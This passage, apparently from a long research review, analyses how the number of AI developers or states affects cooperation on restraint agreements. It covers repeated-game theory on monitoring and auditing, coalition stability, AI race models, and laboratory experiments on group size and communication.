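For example, suppose developers see only the share of the group that is holding back, measured with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is five percentage points. One developer among N changes that share by 1/N, so γ is at most about 8/N. If g = l = 1, payoffs run from −1 to 2, and cheating gains a developer a third of that range. The formula then rules out full restraint in groups of more than about 215 developers at δ = 0.9, and more than about 1,200 at δ = 0.98.

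Pai and colleagues reach a slightly weaker conclusion for private signals. Players may still coordinate through what they have privately seen, but only on conduct close to what is best for each of them in the current period.

### How much information a group needs

Sugaya and Wolitzky let group size, patience and monitoring vary together. Their model distinguishes what a player intends from what happens. For example, a developer might intend to stay within a compute limit but exceed it because of a miscount, or intend to exceed it but stay under because a training run fails. They assume that these accidents are independent across players and that each possible outcome for a player has probability at least π, whatever the player intends. The public signal depends only on the outcomes.

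They measure the signal by its channel capacity, C, which is the most that seeing the signal can reduce uncertainty about the outcomes, on average. A yes-or-no signal carries at most one bit, which is 0.69 in the natural-logarithm units they use.

Their argument combines three steps. If a player's choice strongly affects the signal, the signal must contain a lot of information about that player's outcome. When the accidents are independent, the amounts of information about individual players add up to no more than C, so the average player's share is at most C/N. They then apply their earlier limit relating patience to detectability, and obtain

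average gain from cheating that the group can deter ≤ payoff range × κ × √( δ/(1 − δ) × C/N ), where κ = √2 × (1 − 2π)/π.

If (1 − δ)N/C is large, the right-hand side is close to zero, and the players behave almost as if each cared only about the current period. As with the limit for two players, this holds even if a central body collects all the evidence.

With δ = 0.9, 10% noise and a one-bit signal, the right-hand side becomes the payoff range times √(800/N). Below about 800 players, the bound rules out nothing. If cheating gains a third of the range, as it does when g = l = 1, the bound rules out full restraint above about 7,200 players. It limits the gain the group can deter to a tenth of the range only at about 80,000 players.

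These figures depend heavily on the noise. With the same patience and temptation, the group size above which full restraint becomes impossible falls from about 7,200 to 450 if noise rises from 10% to 25%, and to 28 if noise reaches 40%.

They also assume the best possible one-bit signal, and a particular signal can be much worse. For example, an alarm that goes off whenever at least one player oversteps supports cooperation in a group of any size when nobody makes mistakes. But with 50 players and 10% noise, it goes off in 99.5% of periods even if everyone means to comply, so it provides almost no information. Its capacity is then only about 0.03, and the bound rules out full restraint with 68 or more players.

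Adapting the older methods to let patience vary gives a weaker limit: cooperation fails only when the number of players is large relative to 1/(1 − δ)². In Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem, the number only has to be large relative to 1/(1 − δ). If δ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the group size at which cooperation becomes impossible increases about a hundredfold under the older limit and about tenfold under theirs. Sugaya and Wolitzky add that this improvement applies to conduct averaged over the whole game, not to what players do in any single period.

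### One total or many separate reports

A total fails in large groups because its information capacity stays the same as players join. Sugaya and Wolitzky give as examples a market price, a team's output and the level of use of a shared resource. A statistic on worldwide chip purchases would be another. Even if such a figure can take any value on a continuous scale, a fixed amount of measurement error limits the information in it. On average, a fifth of that information is about each developer when there are 5, and a five-hundredth when there are 500.

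Separate reports on each developer avoid this. Yes-or-no reports on 10 developers have 1,024 possible combinations, and reports on 50 have about 10¹⁵. Total capacity grows in proportion to the number of developers, so C/N stays constant. With error-free reports on what each player did, δ = 0.9 and 10% noise, the bound doesn't restrict cooperation at any N. Sugaya and Wolitzky compare this to eBay and Airbnb, where millions of users can trade because each has their own rating.

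The limit also concerns the average player, but some agreements tempt only a few of their members to cheat. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe one seller who can offer high or low quality to any number of buyers. Buyers gain from buying if quality is high and have no reason to cheat, so the group needs information only about the seller. With 10% noise, a single report on the seller's quality supports trade at any δ above 0.59, whether there is one buyer or a million. Similarly, if a hundred organisations sign an AI agreement but only four could profitably break it, inspectors can concentrate on those four, provided they know which ones they are.

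The bound also depends on accidents being independent. If they are independent only between groups of K players, the bound holds with K × C in place of C. With groups of five, the threshold of 7,200 rises to 36,000. If one shock can affect everybody, as when a shared accounting tool miscounts everyone's compute, the bound no longer tightens as the number of players grows. That removes this particular obstacle, but cooperation may still be difficult.

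### Random auditing

Separate reports on everyone in every period may cost too much. Under random auditing, an inspectorate checks each party with a fixed probability each period and publishes what it finds. A simple case shows how often it has to check. Suppose audits never err, and the others permanently take away the benefits of any developer caught cheating. A developer that cheats until caught earns 1 + g in each period until then. If the audit probability is a, complying pays at least as well when

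a ≥ g(1 − δ)/δ.

With g = 1, the inspectorate must check each developer with probability 11% per period if δ = 0.9, or 2% if developers are more patient (δ = 0.98). This probability does not depend on the number of developers, so the total number of audits grows in proportion to the group. For 50 developers, it is between five and six per period if δ = 0.9 and about one if δ = 0.98.

The audits have to be random. If an inspectorate visited sixty developers in a fixed five-year rotation, each one could break the agreement for almost five years after its visit without risking an audit.

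Real audits also find honest mistakes, so permanent exclusion would gradually remove innocent parties. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that random auditing still works with noise. Their folk theorem covers any arrangement with a separate, independent signal about each player. For random auditing, it requires (1 − δ)N(log N)/C to be close to zero. Their impossibility result applies when (1 − δ)N/C is large, so the two conditions differ mainly by a factor of log N, which is 3.9 for 50 players and 9.2 for 10,000. Random auditing therefore makes nearly the best possible use of limited information.

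In the proof, the players divide time into long blocks. Each player builds up a score during a block, based only on signals about its own conduct, and that score determines how favourable its terms are in the next block. Because of noise, scores drift even when everyone complies. If a player's score drifts too far for the next block's terms to make up for it, that player no longer has a reason to comply, and everyone has to change their conduct for the rest of the block. So even this targeted scheme occasionally disrupts the whole group. The extra factor arises because this disruption becomes more likely as more players keep scores.

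Suppose each player's score drifts too far in one block out of 10,000. At least one player's score then drifts too far in about 0.1% of blocks if there are 10 players, and in about 10% if there are 1,000. Doubling the evidence in each block roughly squares the probability for each player, to one in a hundred million, which lowers the risk for 1,000 players to 0.001%. A modest increase in auditing per player therefore offsets a very large increase in the number of players.

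The theorem requires the gain from cheating to stay bounded as the group grows, so it does not cover a market in which one firm can undercut all the others and take the whole market. It is also a limit result, so it does not give the level of patience that 50 players would need at a given audit rate.

These results describe how the requirements for cooperation change with the number of players. They do not settle whether a few dozen developers could cooperate, which depends on how tempting it is to break the agreement, how noisy the monitoring is, and what kind of evidence it produces. The worked examples suggest that a group of that size would be in much the same position as a pair if it had separate reports on each developer and targeted sanctions, while a single shared alarm could already make cooperation very wasteful or impossible.

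### Evidence scattered among the players

A group can have plenty of information and still not know who cheated. If a thousand traders meet in random pairs each period and each sees only what their own partner does, they observe everything between them. But a trader who was cheated meets the same partner again only about once in a thousand periods, so the threat of personal retaliation deters nobody.

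Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that such a community can still sustain cooperation when each member knows only their own experience. The method is contagion, which Ellison (1994) developed further. A player who meets a cheat starts cheating every later partner, and those partners do the same. The cheating spreads until the original cheat meets partners who cheat too.

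One mistake is enough to start contagion. At first the number of players who cheat nearly doubles each period, and on average contagion reaches practically all of a thousand players in 13 periods and all of a million in about 24. It is also a collective punishment, because it destroys cooperation among players who had nothing to do with the original breach.

In *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024) studied a version that tolerates mistakes. Partners who both cooperate succeed with probability p, and otherwise fail. Each player sees the partner's past successes and failures, and a player who has just failed switches to permanent defection only with some probability. New players regularly replace old ones, so cooperation never dies out completely. Fudenberg and Wolitzky show that no other arrangement does better in this setting,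 provided that partners never settle for one outcome when another available outcome would be better for both.

If p is 0.9, the community's best average payoff is 0.98 when g = 0.1, 0.92 when g = 0.25 and 0.69 when g = 0.5. With the same noise, the earlier two-player formula gives a fixed pair 0.99, 0.97 and 0.94. The community loses more because some cooperators fail only because they met a defector, and may then defect themselves. When g is above 1, the community can't cooperate at all, however low the noise. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that communities have a comparative advantage in low-stakes dealings, such as exchanging advice, whereas an agreement to give up a lead in AI has high stakes.

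### A few who always defect

Ellison also pointed out that one "crazy" player who always defected would ruin contagion, and called the assumption that everyone is rational "fairly implausible" in a large population. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, found that the problem applies well beyond contagion. They studied games in which a player's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many others take each action, so nobody can single out one player for punishment. Some players may be committed defectors, who defect whatever happens.

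Suppose each of a thousand players has a 1% chance of being a committed defector, so the players expect about ten. If a rational player behaves like a committed defector, the others see exactly what they would see if there were one more. Since eleven is about as likely as ten, they react much as they would have anyway, and the rational player can defect at little risk. Every other rational player can reason the same way.

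The paper's bound depends on how much one extra defector stands out. When ten defectors are expected, a committed defector can earn at most about 13% of the payoff range more than a rational player does. If cheating gains a player a third of that range, rational players can hold back in no more than about 38% of periods. With a hundred defectors expected, that share falls to about 12%, and with one expected, the bound doesn't limit how often they can hold back. Neither more patience nor perfect monitoring changes these results.

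The argument relies on uncertainty about the number of committed defectors. If everyone knew there were exactly three, a fourth would be noticed at once and the bound would not apply. The argument is therefore poorly suited to a handful of well-known AI companies, and better suited to hundreds of developers whose intentions nobody knows.

### Keeping a record

Contagion and imitation both do damage because players can't tell who cheated. Kandori also proved a folk theorem for communities whose members carry labels, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, which change by fixed rules according to what each member does. Players can then punish those with bad labels and cooperate with everyone else, knowing only a partner's current label and not their history.

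In 1990 Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast modelled an institution that maintains such labels, based on the private judges of medieval trade fairs. Before dealing with a stranger, a trader pays the judge to check whether the stranger has an unpaid judgment against them. A trader who has been cheated can complain to the judge. If the cheat refuses to pay damages, the judge records this and other traders stay away, so the judge doesn't need police to impose a penalty.

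The record-keeper has to be honest, or at least hard to corrupt. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso 2025) shows when players can do without a trusted centre. Players in the model see only their neighbours' actions and can send messages only to neighbours, and any of them may lie. For any number of players, a folk theorem holds if and only if the network stays connected after the removal of any one player. A ring meets this condition, but a star, in which everyone communicates only through a central hub, does not, because the hub could suppress or invent accusations.

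News of cheating takes time to pass around a ring of players. Benso's method for identifying a cheat uses 14 rounds of messages in a ring of 5 and 4,559 in a ring of 50. At one round a day, the larger ring would need more than twelve years. More links between players would shorten the routes messages take, and a record-keeper that everyone trusts could name the cheat the next day.

A group that can identify cheaters must still choose how to sanction them. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, again studied committed defectors, but let the group reward or punish individuals. In a large population where some players never contribute to a shared benefit, voluntary provision remains impossible even if the group can pay contributors, because rational players will copy a player who never contributes whenever that player can still get more than the population's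 average payoff. Provision becomes possible if the group can penalise non-contributors, including those who never agreed to take part.

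## Theory: races, hold-outs and breaches that cannot be punished afterwards

A penalty deters a developer from cheating only if the developer will still have something to lose when the penalty arrives. A developer that gained a decisive lead from one secret training run might no longer care what its rivals did, and after a catastrophe there might be nobody left to punish. The folk theorems don't cover either case, because they assume that the same game continues after every breach.

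### When cheating can end the game

In the earlier game, restraint pays each developer 1 per period, while a cheat gets 1 + g once and 0 ever after. Let a period now be the time that a secret breakout takes. With probability w the breakout succeeds before anyone can stop it, and the cheat then gets M in every later period. Holding back pays when

δ ≥ g/(1 + g − wM).

If breakouts never succeed, this reduces to the earlier condition. With g = 1 and M = 5, a 10% chance of success raises the required δ from 0.50 to 0.67. At 20%, no δ below 1 is high enough. More patience doesn't help, because a more patient developer places more value on both the agreement and the permanent lead.

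The parties can instead lower w by catching breakouts early. Suppose a breakout takes twelve months and each monthly inspection has a 20% chance of finding it. The breakout goes undetected only 7% of the time, and a δ of 0.60 is enough. If the breakout takes six months, it goes undetected 26% of the time, and no δ is enough.

Early detection also has to leave time for a response. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification methods for AI agreements, does not specify what should follow detection. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) modelled how much time there would be if two countries paused with one six months behind the other. In Gan's example, the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader, so it would need twelve months rather than six to catch a leader that had stopped.

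That gives the leader up to a year to respond if the follower secretly resumes. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so by month 24 the leader would have at most 5.7 months. Deterring a breakout takes more monitoring when there is less time to respond. After 18.9 months the necessary monitoring costs more than a country gains from cooperating, and the agreement fails. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, no agreement would be possible from the start. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, but the mechanism suggests that a pause would last longer if it also limited compute growth.

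### When a breach endangers the cheat too

The risk of a shared catastrophe makes cheating less attractive, because the cheater would suffer with everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modeled two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

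If the risk is low, the firms cannot keep to a safe pace, even if each sees the other's progress at once. At intermediate risk they can, provided each discovers the other's secret progress soon enough. At high risk they can keep to it without any threat of punishment, however long discovery takes, because each firm prefers the safe pace whatever the other has done.

With the profit and discount rates from one of the paper's examples and a constant risk of disaster, the low range ends at a hazard rate of 0.5 and the high range starts at 1. Between these ranges, raising the hazard rate from 0.7 to 0.9 triples the longest delay the agreement can survive, from 0.2 to 0.6 units of time. Both firms know the hazard rate in this model. A real developer that thought the risk was small would act as if the hazard rate were in the low range, whatever the true risk.

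In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also considered firms that cannot restart once they stop. If every firm sees every stop immediately, no equilibrium takes the technology past a certain limit. At that limit, the last active firm would rather stop, so the second-last firm knows that stopping would end the race, and the same reasoning applies back to the first firm. They note that this argument extends to any number of firms.

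The chain depends on firms learning quickly that a rival has stopped, and on their trusting that rivals are willing to stop. If they learn slowly, they may race until disaster strikes. If each thinks it too likely that its rival is the kind of firm that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Fudenberg and Koh analysed this distrust only for two firms, but it probably gets worse with more firms, because each is then more likely to face at least one rival that never stops.

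### One breach among many

If each party independently has a 1% chance of breaking the agreement each year, the chance that none does in a year is 90% with 10 parties and 37% with 100. Over ten years, those chances fall to 37% and 0.004%. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because the least reliable party determines the outcome for everyone.

The calculation applies only to parties that could do the damage alone, before the others could stop them. If a hundred organisations sign but only five can train a frontier model, the chance of a year without a breakout is 95%. Stopping nine out of ten breakouts in time makes an agreement among 100 capable parties as safe as one among 10 with no interception. The 1% risk per party can also change, for example if a new technique makes secret training cheaper for everyone at once.

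A pause by the leaders alone can still help where the danger comes from the most advanced system, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models, because it limits the danger until somebody catches up. The newsletter mtslive, in *America First*, used this reasoning to ask whether the United States could slow AI progress without China, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model.

Leaders achieve less if every developer adds to the danger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three racing labs that each put half their compute into capability research, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed the pace that was best for them jointly, the chance would fall to 6%. If only one did, the other two would cut capability research to 35% of their compute and the chance would fall to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if all three did.

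### Parties that never sign

No authority can make a state join a treaty, so each member has to be better off inside the treaty than outside it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that such agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose there are 100 parties, and each one that holds back loses 2.5 but gives every party, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all of them held back, each would gain 97.5 overall. Two parties would not hold back alone, because each would lose 2.5 and gain only 2, but three would. A coalition of three is stable because if one member left, the other two would stop holding back. In a coalition of four, any member would do better by leaving, because it would avoid the loss of 2.5, lose a benefit of only 1, and still benefit from the other three. So three parties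 hold back and gain 0.5 each, while the other 97 gain 3 each without holding back.

If holding back cost 90.5 instead, the stable coalition would have 91 members, but full cooperation would be worth only 9.5 to each party. Coalitions are small when cooperation matters most because a few parties would then hold back even without the others, so the rest can stay out.

The finding that coalitions are small depends on the chosen payoffs. *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) points out that the consensus on this finding rested on particular numerical forms, and builds a general model to test it. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2022) finds that coalitions can be large if members cooperate only partially.

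AI may differ in a more basic way, because a hold-out may take the lead. If one capable hold-out makes restraint worthless, the others will not hold back without it, so it cannot free-ride on their restraint. The stable outcomes are then that every capable developer joins or that none does.

Trade sanctions can enlarge Barrett's coalitions. In the example with a cost of 2.5, an outsider gains 1.5 by staying out. Suppose each member restricts trade with outsiders, which lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.05 per member. Once 30 parties have joined, outsiders no longer gain by staying out, and everyone else joins too. Below 30, the sanctions are too weak. A minimum-participation clause, under which the treaty takes effect only after a set number have joined, solves this problem because nobody has to hold back until enough others have signed. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals used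 both sanctions and such a clause.

A clause that cancels the treaty unless all 100 parties join may not be enough to prevent free riding without sanctions. If one party refused, the other 99 would still gain 96.5 each by going ahead, so they would probably drop the clause, and the hold-out can foresee this.

Negotiators can also leave out parties that matter little. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* recommends climate talks among the twenty or so largest emitters, and argues that emissions would fall even if those talks split into two or three competing treaties. An AI agreement could similarly start with developers near the frontier and the countries that supply their chips.

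### Breaking and forgiving together

Two developers might also break an agreement jointly, for example by pooling their compute. Ali and Liu (2026) found in *Coalitions in Repeated Games* that patient players can deter groups almost as easily as individuals, unless the members' interests are identical. The agreement names one member of every possible group as its scapegoat. If the group cheats, the others punish the scapegoat as if it had acted alone and pardon everyone else. The scapegoat therefore refuses to take part, and the group cannot act without it.

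The partners could try to compensate the scapegoat. Ali and Liu describe a firm and two suppliers that share a surplus of 10 each period, with 4 for the firm and 3 for each supplier, and δ = 2/3. Suppose that after any side deal between the firm and one supplier, the firm keeps the whole surplus from then on. The firm can secretly give that supplier all 10 in the first period. The supplier's average payoff then rises from 3 to 3.3 and the firm's from 4 to 6.7.

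If everyone can see the payment, the agreement can include a rule that the side deal is disregarded whenever the firm kept less than 4. The firm then takes a loss now and gets no reward later. If the payment is secret, no rule protects the original division. AI companies already sell each other compute and invest in one another, so they could probably disguise such a payment. Ali and Liu also assume that the others see which parties cheated together, which may be harder to establish for AI developers than for firms and their suppliers.

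Groups can also undermine an agreement by forgiving a cheat. In the example with 100 parties, suppose the punishment is that a cheat must hold back for one period while the other 99 press on. Each of the 99 would then get 1 instead of 97.5, so they would all rather skip the punishment. Barrett's second model is a repeated game that rules out such threats, and its conclusion is as pessimistic as the first model's. Ali and Liu find the same weakness in the rule that everyone presses on forever after a breach.

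An unequal punishment can avoid this. Suppose the agreement appoints only two parties to press on while the cheat holds back. Each of the two saves 2.5 and loses 2, so each gains 0.5 by punishing, while the cheat loses 2. That loss offsets the 1.5 the cheat gained if δ is at least 0.75, however many parties there are. But the other 97 parties also lose 2 each, and they might pay the two punishers not to punish the cheat.

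### Formal models of AI races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the usual starting point for modelling how the number of developers affects risk. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the probability that its AI causes no disaster equals its safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures the enmity between teams. Each team chooses only once, so no team can reward or punish another later.

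If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. The extra danger matters to the team only if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n when there are n teams. Each team therefore has less reason to be careful as n rises. The probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en, so doubling the number of teams has the same effect on it as doubling their enmity, e.

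The table gives the probability of disaster from their formulas when enmity is at its maximum (e = 1).

| What each team knows | Range of capability (μ) | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 2 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Its own capability | 2 | 33% | 67% | 82% |
| Everyone's capability | 2 | 42% | 67% | 82% |
| Nobody's capability | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
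| Its own capability | 10 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 9% |
| Everyone's capability | 10 | 10% | 22% | 38% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

More information also raises the risk in this table, but that information is about how capable the rivals are. A team that learns that a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Monitoring compliance can have the opposite effect, because a party that learns that the others are keeping to an agreement has a reason to keep complying. An inspection that revealed both capability and compliance could strengthen that reason while also increasing the pressure to cut safety.

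The effect of n here arises because one team wins and only the winner's safety matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources towards speed and raises the risk. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect reaching their goal to leave them worse off. This result also comes from competition to be first, but it holds the industry's total resources fixed, whereas a new developer may bring its own.

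In other models, the number of players matters because of how the modeller divides the prize. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a two-company race to any number of companies. Safe development moves a company forward by 1 step per round and unsafe development by 1.5. The company in front at the end wins a fixed prize, and companies that tie for first place share it. If all companies have otherwise been safe, one unsafe round therefore lets a company win the whole prize instead of half of it in a two-company race, or a tenth of it in a ten-company race, although the winner then risks losing out through its own unsafe choices.

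Gan's racing model shows how much can depend on such choices. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. Gan assumes here that the total danger at a given pace is the same for any number of labs, so as more join, each lab accounts for a smaller share of the danger and worries less about what it adds. If each lab instead brings a fixed amount of danger, the incentive to race is strongest with three labs and weakens after that. The total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which go up to five labs, because there are more sources of danger.

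Under the first assumption, the best common pace does not depend on the number of labs. More labs make the race worse but leave the outcome of a full agreement unchanged, so they raise the value of having one. They also make returning to the race a stronger threat, which would help deter breaches that the other labs can still respond to. However, with more labs, each one bears a smaller share of the danger that its own cheating creates.

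Safety spending does not replace a limit on speed in this model. When all three labs raise their safety research from 5% to 25% of their compute, they respond by racing harder, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. With the same safety spending and a common pace, it would be 4%. Gan draws the same conclusion about the White House accord of September 2026, which commits six companies to safety controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that much safety research consists of evaluating risks, and that these evaluations are much less useful if a developer cannot slow down in response.

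Some recent models have only two players, so they cannot show how the number of players affects cooperation. Root (2026) models the United States and China in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the same two countries and lists the omission of private companies and smaller states as a limitation. Treating each country as one player assumes that its government can hold back all the developers on its territory.

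## Laboratory experiments on group size

In most of the games described so far, pressing on forever is an equilibrium even when restraint could last, so theory alone can't predict which of the two a group will reach. Experimenters study this by putting people in groups of different sizes and paying them according to how they play. Changing only the number of players is hard. If larger groups cooperate less, but a cheat can also gain more in them, the extra temptation may explain the whole difference.

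### Adding players without adding temptation

Martínez-Martínez and Normann avoided this problem by using the N-player dilemma introduced at the start, in which neither the gain from cheating alone (g) nor the loss from cooperating alone (l) depends on N, so cooperation requires the same patience at every group size. In a typical session, 24 students played 21 repeated games. For each game, the computer reshuffled them into five groups, of two, three, four, six and nine players. Games lasted a minute on average and ended at random. Players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment. Their screens continuously showed what share of the group was cooperating, but not who was defecting.

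Cooperation averaged 57.2% in pairs and 13.2% in groups of nine, falling by about 4.7 percentage points for each added player. The difference between groups of three and groups of four was sharper than these averages suggest. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate as the session went on. From the first seven games to the last seven, their cooperation rates rose by 29 percentage points in pairs and 45 in groups of three. Groups of four or more did not improve. They lost almost all their cooperation within the first minute of a game, and their members rarely if ever all cooperated at once.

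Slow detection can't explain this, because players saw any defection almost immediately. Fast feedback seems to help pairs a great deal. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) had pairs play 60-second games in which they too could switch at any time. The median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90% in most cases.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann also varied the payoffs, using three tables that they called neutral, defensive and offensive.

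| Payoff table | Gain from cheating alone (g) | Loss from cooperating alone (l) | Lowest δ for cooperation, at any group size | Estimated change in cooperation per added player, midway through a session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | about −6 points |
| Defensive | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | about −5 points |
| Offensive | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | about −4 points |

At every group size, players cooperated most with the neutral table and least with the offensive one. With the defensive table, pairs cooperated 65.5% of the time. Group size had no statistically significant effect with the offensive table, but that test measures the effect at the start of a session, before the small groups had learned to cooperate. The last column of the table applies the paper's regression estimates to a one-minute game halfway through a session. At that point, the estimated effect of group size is negative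 with all three tables.

In a second version of the experiment, players could choose any level of cooperation from none to full. They cooperated much less than when they had only two choices, even though they could have started cautiously and built up trust. Only a few pairs came close to full cooperation. An agreement that lets each developer decide how far to slow down may have the same weakness.

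### Confidence in everyone at once

Because the patience required was the same in every group, Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline to strategic uncertainty. Suppose that g = l, and that each of the other players has an independent probability p of following the rule described earlier: hold back until somebody cheats, then press on for good. Otherwise that player always presses on. Holding back in the first period then costs g, whatever the other players do. It brings a lasting benefit only if all N − 1 of them hold back too, so it is worth trying when

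pᴺ⁻¹ × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ g.

To attempt cooperation when g = 1 and δ = 0.75, a player has to be 33% confident that a single partner will cooperate, 69% confident in each of three others, or 89% confident in each of nine. Cooperation is an equilibrium in all three groups, but attempting it takes more trust in the larger ones.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann did not measure what the players believed, and the smaller harm from each defection in larger groups may also have contributed. With the neutral table, a defector in a pair cuts the partner's payoff from 14 to 6, while one defector in a group of nine cuts everyone else's payoff only from 14 to 13. People may not have bothered to respond to a breach that barely hurt them, which is closer to Olson's explanation for why large groups fail.

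That could not have happened in the experiment in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024), because a single defection hurt every other player as much as if the whole group had defected. Players learned only whether everyone else had cooperated. Each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another. Each player earned $20 in a round if all cooperated and $11 if all defected. Cooperating cost a player either $9 or $1, depending on the version. The table shows how the players behaved in the last five of 20 repeated games, when they had plenty of experience.

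| Players | Cost of cooperating | Confidence needed in each other player | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in later rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $9 | 33% | 50.3% | 45.0% |
| 4 | $9 | 69% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 4 | $1 | 33% | 79.2% | 40.9% |
| 10 | $1 | 69% | 35.7% | 18.5% |

Going from two players to four at a cost of $9 nearly eliminated cooperation. In 1,145 rounds, all four members of a group cooperated only once. Cutting the cost to $1 offset the effect of the two extra players, at least after the first round, as the calculation of the necessary confidence predicts. In the other two cases, the calculation predicts equal cooperation, but groups of ten cooperated much more than groups of four. Even so, no player in a group of ten saw all nine others cooperate in those last five games.

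When players moved from groups of four to pairs halfway through a session, first-round cooperation jumped from 18% to 60%. When they moved from pairs to groups of four, it declined gradually and reached 17% by the last game. A restraint agreement that works between two developers might therefore survive for a while after two more join, and then fail.

Boczoń and colleagues tested groups of four in which any two cooperators were enough for the group to succeed. These groups succeeded in 25.5% of rounds, compared with 36% for pairs and 0% for groups of four in which everyone had to cooperate. Requiring only two cooperators created a new difficulty, because the group had to settle which two would cooperate and which two would take advantage of them. An AI agreement that requires restraint from only a few developers would avoid this difficulty if it named those developers.

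### What talking changes

If players fail to cooperate mainly because they doubt each other, letting them talk should help. Boczoń and colleagues tested this in the setting where cooperation had been lowest, with four players and a cost of $9. Before each of the last ten games, all four members of a group could exchange any messages they liked, but they had no way to enforce promises. First-round cooperation rose from nearly zero to 98.8%, and cooperation in later rounds reached 80.6%.

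The effect of the messages is stronger evidence for strategic uncertainty than the comparison of group sizes, because the messages changed neither the payoffs nor the number of players. Boczoń and colleagues caution that their experiment can't show exactly how the messages worked. Players may have learned what the others intended to do, or may have found it easier to trust people they had talked to.

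In another version, the chance of a further round was only 50%, which with g = 1 is exactly the minimum for cooperation to be an equilibrium. Messages brought first-round cooperation to 30%, but it fell to 4.4% in later rounds. Communication therefore helped groups cooperate when the chance of a further round was well above the minimum, but did little when it was at the minimum.

Boczoń and colleagues tested messages only in groups of four, so their results don't show whether messages would produce cooperation in a group of ten or fifty. The condition above suggests why it may be harder. If a conversation leaves each player 95% confident that each of the others will cooperate, the chance that all the others cooperate is 86% in a group of four, 63% in a group of ten and 8% in a group of fifty. With δ = 0.75 and g = 1, cooperation requires that chance to be at least a third, so the conversation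 would be enough for ten players but not for fifty.

The kind of communication also matters. Boczoń and colleagues cite surveys of earlier experiments in which restricted messages usually gave colluding players small, temporary gains, while free conversation gave them large, lasting ones. A company's public statement that it would pause if its rivals did may be more like a restricted message than a negotiation in which rivals can answer.

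### Experimental markets

Experiments on competition among firms show a similar drop in cooperation as groups grow. In *Two are few and four are many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) had groups of two to five students act as firms that each chose how much to produce. When there were two firms, they often produced less than the one-period equilibrium predicts. Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013) note in *Cooperation in Small Groups* that as the number of firms rose, they tended to produce more than that equilibrium predicts.

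Adding firms to a market normally makes it more competitive even if nobody tries to collude, so lower prices alone would be weak evidence that larger groups collude less. Several experiments separate the two effects. Fouraker and Siegel (1963) and Dolbear and colleagues (1968) used markets in which the predicted price did not depend on the number of firms, and both found higher prices in smaller markets. Orzen (2008) used a market in which theory predicted higher prices with more firms, but markets with two firms were more collusive than markets with four.

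Pooled data from earlier experiments also suggest that group size affects cooperation. Martínez-Martínez and Normann used figures from Engel's meta-analysis of oligopoly experiments to check whether their own study would be large enough to detect an effect. They simulated 1,000 studies of the same size, and group size had a significant effect in more than 96.9% of them. They also found that groups larger than three rarely reach full cooperation, and cite Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018) in support.

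### When larger groups cooperate more

*Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II* (2015) reports that laboratory experiments have variously found that larger groups cooperate more, that they cooperate less, and that size has no effect. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the benefits of cooperation change as a group grows.

In a public-goods game, each player receives some tokens and decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common account. A kept token is worth 1 to that player alone, while a contributed token is worth a fixed amount, the return per head, to every member of the group. If the return per head is 0.3, the contributor loses 0.7 on each token in a group of any size. But the token is worth 1.2 in total to a group of four and 30 to a group of a hundred, so somebody who cares even slightly about the other members has much more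 reason to contribute in the larger group.

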